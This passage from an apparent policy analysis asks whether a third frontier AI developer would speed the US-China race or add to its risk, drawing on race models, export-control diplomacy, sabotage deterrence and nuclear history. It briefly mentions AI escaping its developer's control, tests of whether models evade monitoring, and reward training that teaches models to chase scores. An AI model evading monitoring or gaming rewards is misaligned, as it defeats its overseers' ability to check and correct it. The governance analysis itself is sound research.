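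The article also shows how useful the story of a race has been to American companies. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. This is a good reason to distrust what American companies say about China, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese developers want.

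By 2026 some Chinese developers were saying openly that they wanted AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a leading force in developing it. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, planned to spend the proceeds of its domestic share listing on the same goal. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). In September a top Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The Chinese government acknowledged that AI might escape human control, but it wanted to catch up first.

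Some of this disagreement is about what "race" means. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says that officials care most about state control and wide domestic use. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On this evidence, Chinese companies are racing to catch up with American ones, with their government's encouragement and far fewer chips, but the two governments are not racing each other to superintelligence.

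Fear could still lead the US to race even if China were not racing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down so that safety research could catch up, but only by as much as the American lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that anxiety about losing matters more than the measured gap, which has lasted for at least a year. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China may feel forced to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

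If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that most of the racing is between American companies, a Korean or European developer would be roughly the sixth serious competitor, even though its country would be the third. Counting companies instead of countries greatly changes the arithmetic below.

### Why more attempts bring an earlier success

Suppose that two developers are each trying to reach some milestone, such as an AI that can do all of its developer's research. Each has a constant chance of success per month and would need six years on average if it were alone. When the attempts are independent, the rates add up:

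expected time to the first success = 1 ÷ (sum of the developers' yearly rates)

Two developers with a rate of 1/6 a year have a combined rate of 1/3, so the first success comes after three years on average. An equal third developer raises the combined rate to 1/2 and cuts the wait to two years. A third developer with a fifth of the others' rate adds only 1/30. The lower half of this table starts instead from five equal leaders, each slow enough that the first success still takes three years:

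| Developers | Average time to the first success |
|---|---|
| Two equal leaders | 3 years |
| Two leaders and an equal newcomer | 2 years |
| Two leaders and a newcomer at a fifth of their rate | 2.7 years |
| Five equal leaders | 3 years |
| Five leaders and an equal newcomer | 2.5 years |
| Five leaders and a newcomer at a fifth of their rate | 2.9 years |

So a weak newcomer saves a little over three months if there are two leaders, and about six weeks if there are five.

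Even these small effects are probably overestimates. They assume a constant chance of success, but each frontier model builds on the one before it, so a developer that started last week is less likely to succeed next month than an equally well-funded one that has been working for ten years. A newcomer that learns by distilling other developers' models is especially unlikely to succeed first. If it always stayed six months behind, its own work would never make the first success come sooner, though it might help the leaders by publishing methods they could use, as DeepSeek has done.

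#### Whether the newcomer adds chips or takes them

The attempts also draw on the same limited supply of chips, so a newcomer may take chips from the leaders instead of adding to the total. In the more ambitious scenario from Europe 2031, tripling Europe's share of the world's AI compute lowers the American share by about 9 percentage points and the Chinese share by about 1.5, while the world's total hardly changes. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall only slightly, from about 4.6:1 to 4.4:1.

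If a developer's rate of success is proportional to its chips, moving chips to a newcomer leaves the combined rate where it was. The average wait is three years with two developers and still three years with three. The result changes if chips are more useful in some hands than in others:

- If extra chips bring diminishing returns, splitting them helps. With rates that grow as the square root of the number of chips, three equal developers sharing the chips of two would need about two and a half years.
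- If a developer needs some minimum number of chips to have any chance, splitting them can hurt. Suppose the newcomer ends up with a fifth as many chips as each leader but stays below that minimum. Each leader has lost about 9% of its chips, and the first success comes after 3.3 years.

Most middle powers seem closer to the second case, since they would have enough chips for a respectable model but not for the experiments behind a new one. A single national programme would cause very little delay, though. South Korea's 10,000 Rubin GPUs equal about 0.3% of the world's AI compute in May 2026. A coalition that bought the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan would take a substantial share of the supply and would presumably have a real chance of reaching the milestone itself.

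A newcomer could still increase total computing power by paying for new memory factories, or by having electricity ready for chips that would otherwise wait elsewhere for a grid connection. Europe 2031 considers the second possibility for Europe but leaves open whether European sites would be faster or slower. Over several years, higher demand should also lead manufacturers to expand, so the argument from limited supply is strongest for the rest of this decade.

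#### What Loury found about rivals and spending

This section has so far treated each developer's effort as fixed. In reality, companies decide how much to spend partly in response to their competitors, so a newcomer might lead them to spend more or less. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) analyses this for identical firms competing for a prize that only the first to succeed receives. In its model, a firm that spends more tends to succeed sooner.

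In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because someone else is more likely to win before its extra spending pays off. But under a fairly mild condition on how strongly firms react to each other, adding a firm still brings the first success sooner despite these cuts. Suppose a firm's rate of success grows with the square root of its spending, firms discount future income by 5% a year, and with two firms the first success takes three years on average. When a third firm enters, each cuts its spending by about 14%, and the average wait falls to about 2.2 years, compared with 2 years if none had cut spending. Total spending rises by 28%.

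Some of this spending is wasteful. Loury shows that too many firms enter and that they spend more than would be best for them as a group, since each ignores the losses its success imposes on the others. This supports critics who think that several national AI programmes would mostly duplicate each other's work.

Loury's result depends on there being a single prize, however. Delbono and Lambertini studied a research race between firms that also compete in selling the product. In their simulations, more competition could raise the industry's total research effort, lower it, or raise it at first and then lower it. This arguably describes today's AI market better, since developers sell to the same customers year after year. Loury's single prize fits what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the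 first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to automate its own research, pull away from everyone else and gain overwhelming military power. Someone who doubts that any lead could be so decisive has less reason to expect Loury's result to hold for AI.

### The Armstrong model of safety

An earlier success is itself a safety problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that hurried development leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. By the simple calculation above, a weak third developer would leave safety researchers with about three months less, and an equal one would leave them with a year less. Competition could also make developers less careful with the time they have.

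*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this second effect. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

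Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

#### Why only second place matters

When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader wins, but the second team limits how careful it can be. Let the leader's advantage in capability be Δ, its safety *s* and the second team's enmity *e*. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it can then expect about *s* − Δ. Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile whenever

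*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e* (its lead divided by the level of enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. A third team 0.5 behind the leader makes no difference, because the second team is closer. A third team 0.1 behind would halve the leader's safety and raise the risk to 90%.

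To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum. If the maximum is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three. With full enmity, a third team therefore raises the average risk from 2/3 to 3/4.

This assumes that the third team is as likely as the others to be very good, which overstates every candidate's prospects. If the third team could reach at most half the capability the others might, the risk would rise from 67% to 72%, and if it could reach at most a fifth, to 68%. Adding a sixth team equal to the other five would raise the risk from 83% to 86%. These risk levels follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the comparisons suggest that a weak or late entrant adds little risk.

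#### Other assumptions about information and enmity

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* cover more cases. A higher maximum capability means that skill matters more and cutting corners gains less.

| What teams know | Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
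| Everyone's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 53% |
| Everyone's capability | 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 17% |
| Only their own capability | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 3.1% |

Three teams with half the enmity are safer than two bitter enemies, so relations between the developers can matter more than their number. In the last row, more teams make the race safer, which is counterintuitive. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But this result requires that skill matters a great deal and that teams don't know their rivals' capability. Frontier developers hide their strongest internal models but publish benchmark results for the rest, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows.

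*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and adds a formula for each team's expected payoff. With full enmity and everyone's capability known, adding an equal third team cuts that payoff from 1/6 to 1/12. The two existing teams therefore have a strong reason to keep a capable third team out or to merge with it.

### Why a distant third might still matter

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's mistakes. That makes sense if only the first powerful AI matters, but a model that comes third can also help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Suppose the two leaders each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in some period, and a less experienced third developer has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, adding the third developer raises the chance of at least one accident from just under 10% to about 19%. Rendall and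 colleagues make a related point about the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone.

Some evidence suggests that developers who are behind would be less cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments and companies may behave differently from people playing a game. But Mint found a similar attitude among some engineers at top Chinese laboratories, who thought existential danger was remote because their own models were still behind the American ones. A Korean or European team might well think the same.

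A lagging third developer that cut corners on safety might also lead the others to do so, since unsafe choices in the experiment depended partly on the opponent's previous choice. However, the leaders would need a reason to respond to a developer that could not beat them, such as losing customers to it.

#### Races with many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses one level of safety for the whole race. Later researchers divided the race into rounds, so developers can react to each other and the world can react to them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay for precautions in every round and unsafe ones move faster, but each unsafe round increases a developer's chance of a setback. The setback harms only that developer, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful.

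*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers may discover that a developer has ignored safety and refuse its product. Otherwise, developers share the market in proportion to their speed. Suppose unsafe development is one and a half times as fast and precautions cost a tenth of the market's total value per round. Against one safe rival, a developer earns more in that round by being safe if the chance of discovery is above 33%. If the same rule applied to three developers, the chance would have to be above 46%, because each safe developer would have a smaller market share to pay for the same precautions.

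Better detection could make up for that, and adding inspectors is easier than removing competitors. So in this model a third developer is dangerous mainly where nobody checks what developers do.

#### If the leaders wanted to slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses Amodei's proposal as a game between two firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of that research. At intermediate levels of danger, two outcomes are stable: both firms race, or both pace themselves. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing remains stable even if it advances almost as fast as the firms can.

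A third firm would be another player that might prefer to race. At first its racing would add no danger, since the danger depends only on the most capable firm. But if the leaders dropped to half speed, a third firm half a year behind would catch up in a year, and the leaders would have to speed up again or lose the lead. A third firm two years behind would take four years to catch up. This pressure on the leaders to speed up is the clearest way a third developer could make AI less safe without ever being first, though Chinese developers already limit how long the leaders can slow down in the same way. A newcomer would shorten that time only if it were closer to the frontier than the Chinese developers, or if it refused to slow down after they had agreed to.

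### Could a careful newcomer raise standards?

Some supporters of a third centre think it would make AI safer, because a democratic government or coalition could insist on reliability. In the Armstrong model, this does not work while the newcomer is behind, because adding a rival, however careful, can never let the leader take more precautions. But a friendly newcomer does less harm than a hostile one. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could differ between teams. If China's enmity towards the leader is 1 and the newcomer's is 0.4, the newcomer adds no pressure until its gap to the leader is less than 40% of China's.

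The benefits would have to come from factors outside the model, such as shared research. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent AI, so whoever learns how to control one has an incentive to share the method, and others are likely to adopt it. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

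The comparison works best for safety methods that barely slow development. A state that already wanted to control its warheads lost nothing by adding a lock. An AI developer would probably welcome a better test for deception just as readily, but would be much less willing to adopt a method that delayed each model by six months. A country also doesn't need a frontier developer to do safety research, as Britain's AI Security Institute shows, although some experiments require full access to a frontier model and the freedom to retrain it.

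A newcomer might also show that a country can regulate AI strictly and still compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the common claim that safety rules make a country lose its lead, and argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. This may not carry over to AI, where a few months matter much more than in car manufacturing. A model built under strict rules in Paris or Seoul would be far better evidence than research on environmental rules, provided it was close to the frontier, and American companies would find it harder to tell legislators that such rules were unworkable. If the model came a year late, opponents of regulation would cite it as proof that strict rules make a country fall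 behind.

Anthropic is the nearest thing to a real test of this question. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found it, according to Transformer. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government had also been asking companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic also became one of the leaders of the race its founders had worried about, and Amodei now wants the democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". A careful third developer could likewise spread better safety practices while adding to the competition.

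## How Washington and Beijing would respond to a third developer

The American and Chinese governments would probably judge a new frontier developer by who could use its models and who could cut off its supplies. The developer's home country could side with the United States, stay independent, or work with both powers.

| Position | Washington gains | Washington fears | Beijing gains | Beijing fears |
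|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ally | More AI capacity on its side, and a buyer of American chips | Leaks, lost sales, less influence over the ally | Another laboratory to spy on or learn from | A larger combined lead for its rivals |
| Independent | An alternative to Chinese models | Being unable to put pressure on others by withholding models | Less American influence over other countries | Fewer users of Chinese open-weight models |
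| Open to both | Some insight into Chinese AI | Chinese companies getting chips or methods through it | Access to those chips and methods, and a market | Chinese methods reaching American companies |

Most candidates, including South Korea, Japan, Britain, Canada and most EU members, have defence treaties with the United States, and no candidate has one with China. American pressure therefore matters more to them than Chinese pressure.

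### Pax Silica and American pressure

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other supplies that AI needs. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration in December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists frontier models as one area for partnership, and its signatories promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The promise is not binding, and six months later the June suspension cut off all of Washington's partners.

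The European Union joined that same month, after initial opposition from France. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as contributing to Europe's technological sovereignty. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said at an event held by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems should be "the global default".

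In a July cable, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats to argue that other countries would waste time and resources by developing competing AI from scratch. He also denied that the government had a "magic button" for switching off American technology, according to Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026). So Washington apparently wants its partners to supply parts and buy American models rather than build their own frontier models.

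On 15 November ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. Six of them are candidates: Britain, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to protect "sensitive technologies", including software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage, according to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). That definition would presumably cover a frontier model. Developers in South Korea, Japan and the Emirates publish their models' weights or plan to, and Washington could cite the declaration to ask them to stop. If they did, their models would be much less useful to countries that want one nobody can switch off.

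Pax Silica offers little money. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund, about a fourteenth of what South Korea's government plans to spend on its frontier programme. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish whether any of the $250 million had been spent.

#### The draft letter

Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that Washington was preparing to exclude countries from its AI coalition, Pax Silica, if they also joined a rival one. The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries and regions that signed a statement on AI in June. That statement favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In the draft letter, the department warns that Pax Silica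 members cannot also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

The draft letter's immediate target was China's new AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But Brookings notes that the draft never names China, so Washington could use the same words against a group of middle powers that wanted to build AI together. This seems a real risk for a joint project with its own rules on exports and sharing. A purely national programme, such as South Korea's, is harder to call an "initiative" with conflicting expectations. The letter was only an undated draft, and Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it.

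#### Chip licences and security ties

Washington can take stronger measures than sending letters. Brookings expects that the US government might attach conditions to licences for advanced GPUs, restrict what customers may do with rented computing power, use security relationships to discourage governments from taking part, or invoke Section 232, which lets a president impose tariffs on national-security grounds.

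Signing American declarations gives a country little protection from American export controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department announced its new rule on overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American company could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean developer. None of the five countries is a leading candidate to become the third centre, but Washington could easily add others to the list.

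President Trump went further after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week. He said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, and suggested that exporting advanced chips had let other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He admitted he had not yet discussed the ban with his advisers. In the same week he said China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Washington and Beijing could therefore change a third developer's chip supply through a bargain in which it had no part.

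### What China offers

China's counterpart to Pax Silica is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The agreement commits WAICO to international cooperation and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

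By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing (Mchunu 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories (The Business Times, *Waico*), so WAICO has not attracted the countries best placed to build a third centre.

Beijing does not ask countries to choose sides. Its ambassador in Washington even invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. In October a Brussels news outlet reported that China had also offered the EU a place, but Russia's Interfax news agency reported that the European Commission denied receiving an official invitation. These offers require very little of China, and each refusal supports its claim that the West is the side dividing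 the world.

Open-weight models are the more valuable part of China's offer. They make a country less dependent on Washington and help a would-be third developer, as they helped the Emirates' K2 Horizon. But they also take away many of the customers who might have paid for a new developer's own models. China could therefore encourage another country's independence from Washington while making a third frontier developer harder to finance.

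China would probably be less welcoming to a developer closely tied to the United States. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China halted group tours there in 2017 and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land, but South Korea kept the system. China also dominates the refining of rare earths, which chip-making equipment needs, so it could put similar pressure on Samsung or ASML. But that would push their governments closer to Washington, so Beijing has good reason to do it only in response to something it considers a serious threat.

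### Which countries' researchers work with whom

Research ties are another sign of where the candidates stand. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analyses about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each pair of countries, it compares the number of joint papers and citations with the number expected by chance, given how much each country publishes. This stops large countries from looking close merely because they publish a lot.

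From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significantly more joint papers than expected with 46 countries, while China did with 17. The two did not have a significant tie with each other. The table shows how the candidates' ties changed from 2000 to 2021 and whether their governments signed the San Francisco Declaration.

| Country | Ties to the United States | Ties to China | Signed in November 2026 |
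|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stronger | Weaker | Yes |
| Germany | Stronger | Weaker | No |
| France | Stronger | Stronger | No |
| Canada | Stronger | Stronger | No |
| Japan | Stronger | Stronger | Yes |
| Israel | Stronger | Stronger | Yes |
| South Korea | Weaker | Stronger | Yes |
| India | Weaker | Stronger | Yes |

South Korea, probably the strongest candidate, moved towards China in research but sides with the United States in diplomacy. Germany moved the other way in research and did not sign. Scientific ties are evidently a poor guide to which side a government will take, at least when it needs American chips or protection.

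The table shows changes in ties rather than their strength, and India still had a significant tie to the United States despite the decline. The classification of some countries is also uncertain, since Gallo and colleagues place Australia and Spain with the countries moving towards both powers in one passage and with those moving towards China in another. The collaboration data end before the American chip controls of 2022 and the boom that followed ChatGPT. The main practical conclusion is that researchers in France, Canada, Japan and Israel had growing connections to both powers, which would help a developer that wanted to be open to both.

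### Deterrence by sabotage

So far the pressure has been commercial and diplomatic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that a state also has a motive to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer.

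Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and might finally bomb power plants or data centres. Because every state expects this, none rushes to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres away from cities.

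The proposal has difficulties even with two countries. Each has to recognise when ordinary AI development has turned into a bid for dominance, which is much harder to detect than a missile launch. Frontier developers release a new model every few months, and an automated research programme might look much like any other use of a data centre. The threat also has to be believable. Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but bombing one in Texas or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power.

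#### What changes with three

A third country able to sabotage the others would make a secret bid for superintelligence riskier. If each rival has an even chance of noticing and stopping the bid, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50% with one rival to 75% with two. The chance of an unjustified attack would also rise, from 10% to 19% if each rival has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless training run for a bid. These figures assume that the rivals act independently, but rivals might share intelligence or each wait for the other to take the risk.

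Working out whom to blame for an attack is a bigger problem. If someone secretly sabotages an American training run today, China is the obvious suspect. With a third capable country, there would be two suspects. Suppose China were three times as likely as the third country to be responsible. Without further evidence, American investigators would blame China and be wrong a quarter of the time. The United States might then retaliate against the wrong country, or do nothing because it was unsure. If it usually did nothing, covert sabotage would become safer and more tempting. The third country could even attack one power in the hope that the victim would blame the other, a danger that Cold War strategists called catalytic war.

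Technical evidence would often narrow this down, though perhaps slowly. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged involvement. A direct line between governments would help with urgent denials, but the AI safety channel reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* connects only Washington and Beijing.

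The response would also depend on whether the third developer is in a country allied with the United States. If it were in South Korea or Japan, a Chinese attack on its data centres could bring in the United States under a defence treaty. A developer in a non-aligned country would lack that protection, and both powers might distrust it. Washington would have little need to sabotage it, because refusing licences for its next chips would be legal, easy and much less dangerous.

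China's nuclear programme shows how two powers might deal with an unwelcome third. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would help restrain China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested a bomb the following year. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the Americans would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and Washington opposed the idea. China was probably safer because its two stronger rivals never wanted to stop it at the same time. A third AI developer would be in most danger if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop it.

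### The British and French bombs

Supporters of national AI projects can point to a more encouraging nuclear case. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs under an agreement Churchill and Roosevelt made in Quebec in 1943. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about that agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. As with the June suspension, an ally lost access under a rule that was not aimed at it.

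Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, tested one in October 1952, and tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. The next day the two governments signed an agreement that is still in force.

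The amendment's wording makes this unusually good evidence that a country can regain access to another's technology by developing its own. But Britain had had the atomic bomb for almost six years by then, and Washington had relaxed the rules only slightly. Washington changed its position partly because of the hydrogen bomb and partly because of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, which convinced American leaders that they needed their allies' scientists. A country that builds a good AI model may also have to wait for access until Washington is frightened enough to want its help.

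Cooperation also made Britain less independent. It came to rely on American missiles, and in 1962 Washington cancelled Skybolt, the missile Britain had planned to buy. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded Kennedy to sell him Polaris missiles instead. So the British bomb did more to restore the partnership with the United States than to let Britain do without it. A South Korean or European model might bring similar benefits, such as guaranteed access to better American models, without creating a lasting third centre.

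France chose to develop its nuclear weapons independently. It tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and in January 1963 President de Gaulle turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated military command. The United States had formally barred help for the French programme in 1964, and it held up exports of large computers that the weapons designers wanted. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, more than eight years after its first atomic bomb, whereas Britain had needed about five. In the 1970s the Nixon administration began to help the French programme secretly.

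Britain and France both eventually got American help with nuclear weapons, but France could wait for it because it could produce its own plutonium and enriched uranium. A French AI developer has no comparable source of chips. It would also have less time to wait, because a frontier model is out of date within months. Britain waited twelve years from the McMahon Act to the 1958 agreement, and an atomic bomb from 1952 was still a dangerous weapon in 1958.

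### Are three powers less stable than two?

Political scientists have long disagreed about how many great powers make for a stable world. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964, and more fully in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), that two is best. Each superpower knows whom to watch and relies mainly on its own strength, so it can tolerate an ally changing sides. With several powers, governments misjudge who will support whom.

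Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view, also in 1964. They argued that adding powers increases the number of pairs, from three pairs among three powers to ten among five, so each government has to divide its attention. A country with two rivals can give each only half the attention it would give a single one, and it need not assume every new weapon is aimed at it. By this reasoning, a third AI developer could weaken Washington's fixation on Beijing, but perhaps only if Washington regarded the third country as a rival, which is unlikely for an ally.

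Randall Schweller thinks a system of three powers is particularly unstable because two can join forces against the third. In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), he argues that the outcome depends on how strong each power is and whether it is satisfied with its position. He counts a state as a pole, one of the powers that shape the system, only if it has more than half the strength of the strongest state.

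By Schweller's test, a third AI developer might not count. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as bipolar, but even China would fail the test on compute, since it has only about a seventh as much as the United States. No candidate comes close to China. The result is different if the measure is model quality, because China is only about half a year behind.

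These theories are weak evidence about AI companies because they concern war between great powers, and there are few historical cases with exactly three such powers. But the distribution of compute suggests which alliances would matter. The rest of the world combined, including China, has well under half as much AI compute as the United States, so a third developer could not close the gap by joining China. If it joined the United States, it would hardly change the US side's total compute, but it might bring memory chips or chip-making machines that China could not replace.

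## Agreements and oversight with three or more centres

A limit on AI development needs a definition of what is prohibited, a way to detect violations, and a response that deters them. In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a limit for AI companies. The companies still disagree about the definition, and a frontier developer in a third country would also complicate detection and response.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

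In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but they would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman address other laboratories and don't specify a numerical limit, an inspector or a penalty. They complain that when OpenAI paused its strongest models in September, it didn't know whether its competitors were applying comparable standards.

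They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p* at each of *N* positions in a test text, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (sum of ln *p* over all positions), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower numbers are better.

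Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but pointed out that loss ignores the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. Figures from Kaplan's reply in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show how much that leaves out:

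| OpenAI model | Loss after initial training | Capability score, on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the better model. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine checks including capability tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working on site, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

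Training compute is easier to define, but it has the same weakness. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A limit at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a developer below it is not necessarily behind. The middle powers' models, however, are also behind on benchmarks. Smaller training runs are also harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,000 H100s for three months, drawing roughly four megawatts, so inspectors looking for giant data centres could easily overlook it.

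### Adding a third party

A third developer would make the definition harder to agree on. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity scores depend on each developer's training data and on how its model divides text into tokens. A South Korean model trained on less English than its American rivals might look weaker on an English test than it was. A model trained mostly by distillation and reinforcement learning might also be much more capable than its loss suggested. To compare the models fairly, the parties would need a secret set of test texts, held by someone they all trusted.

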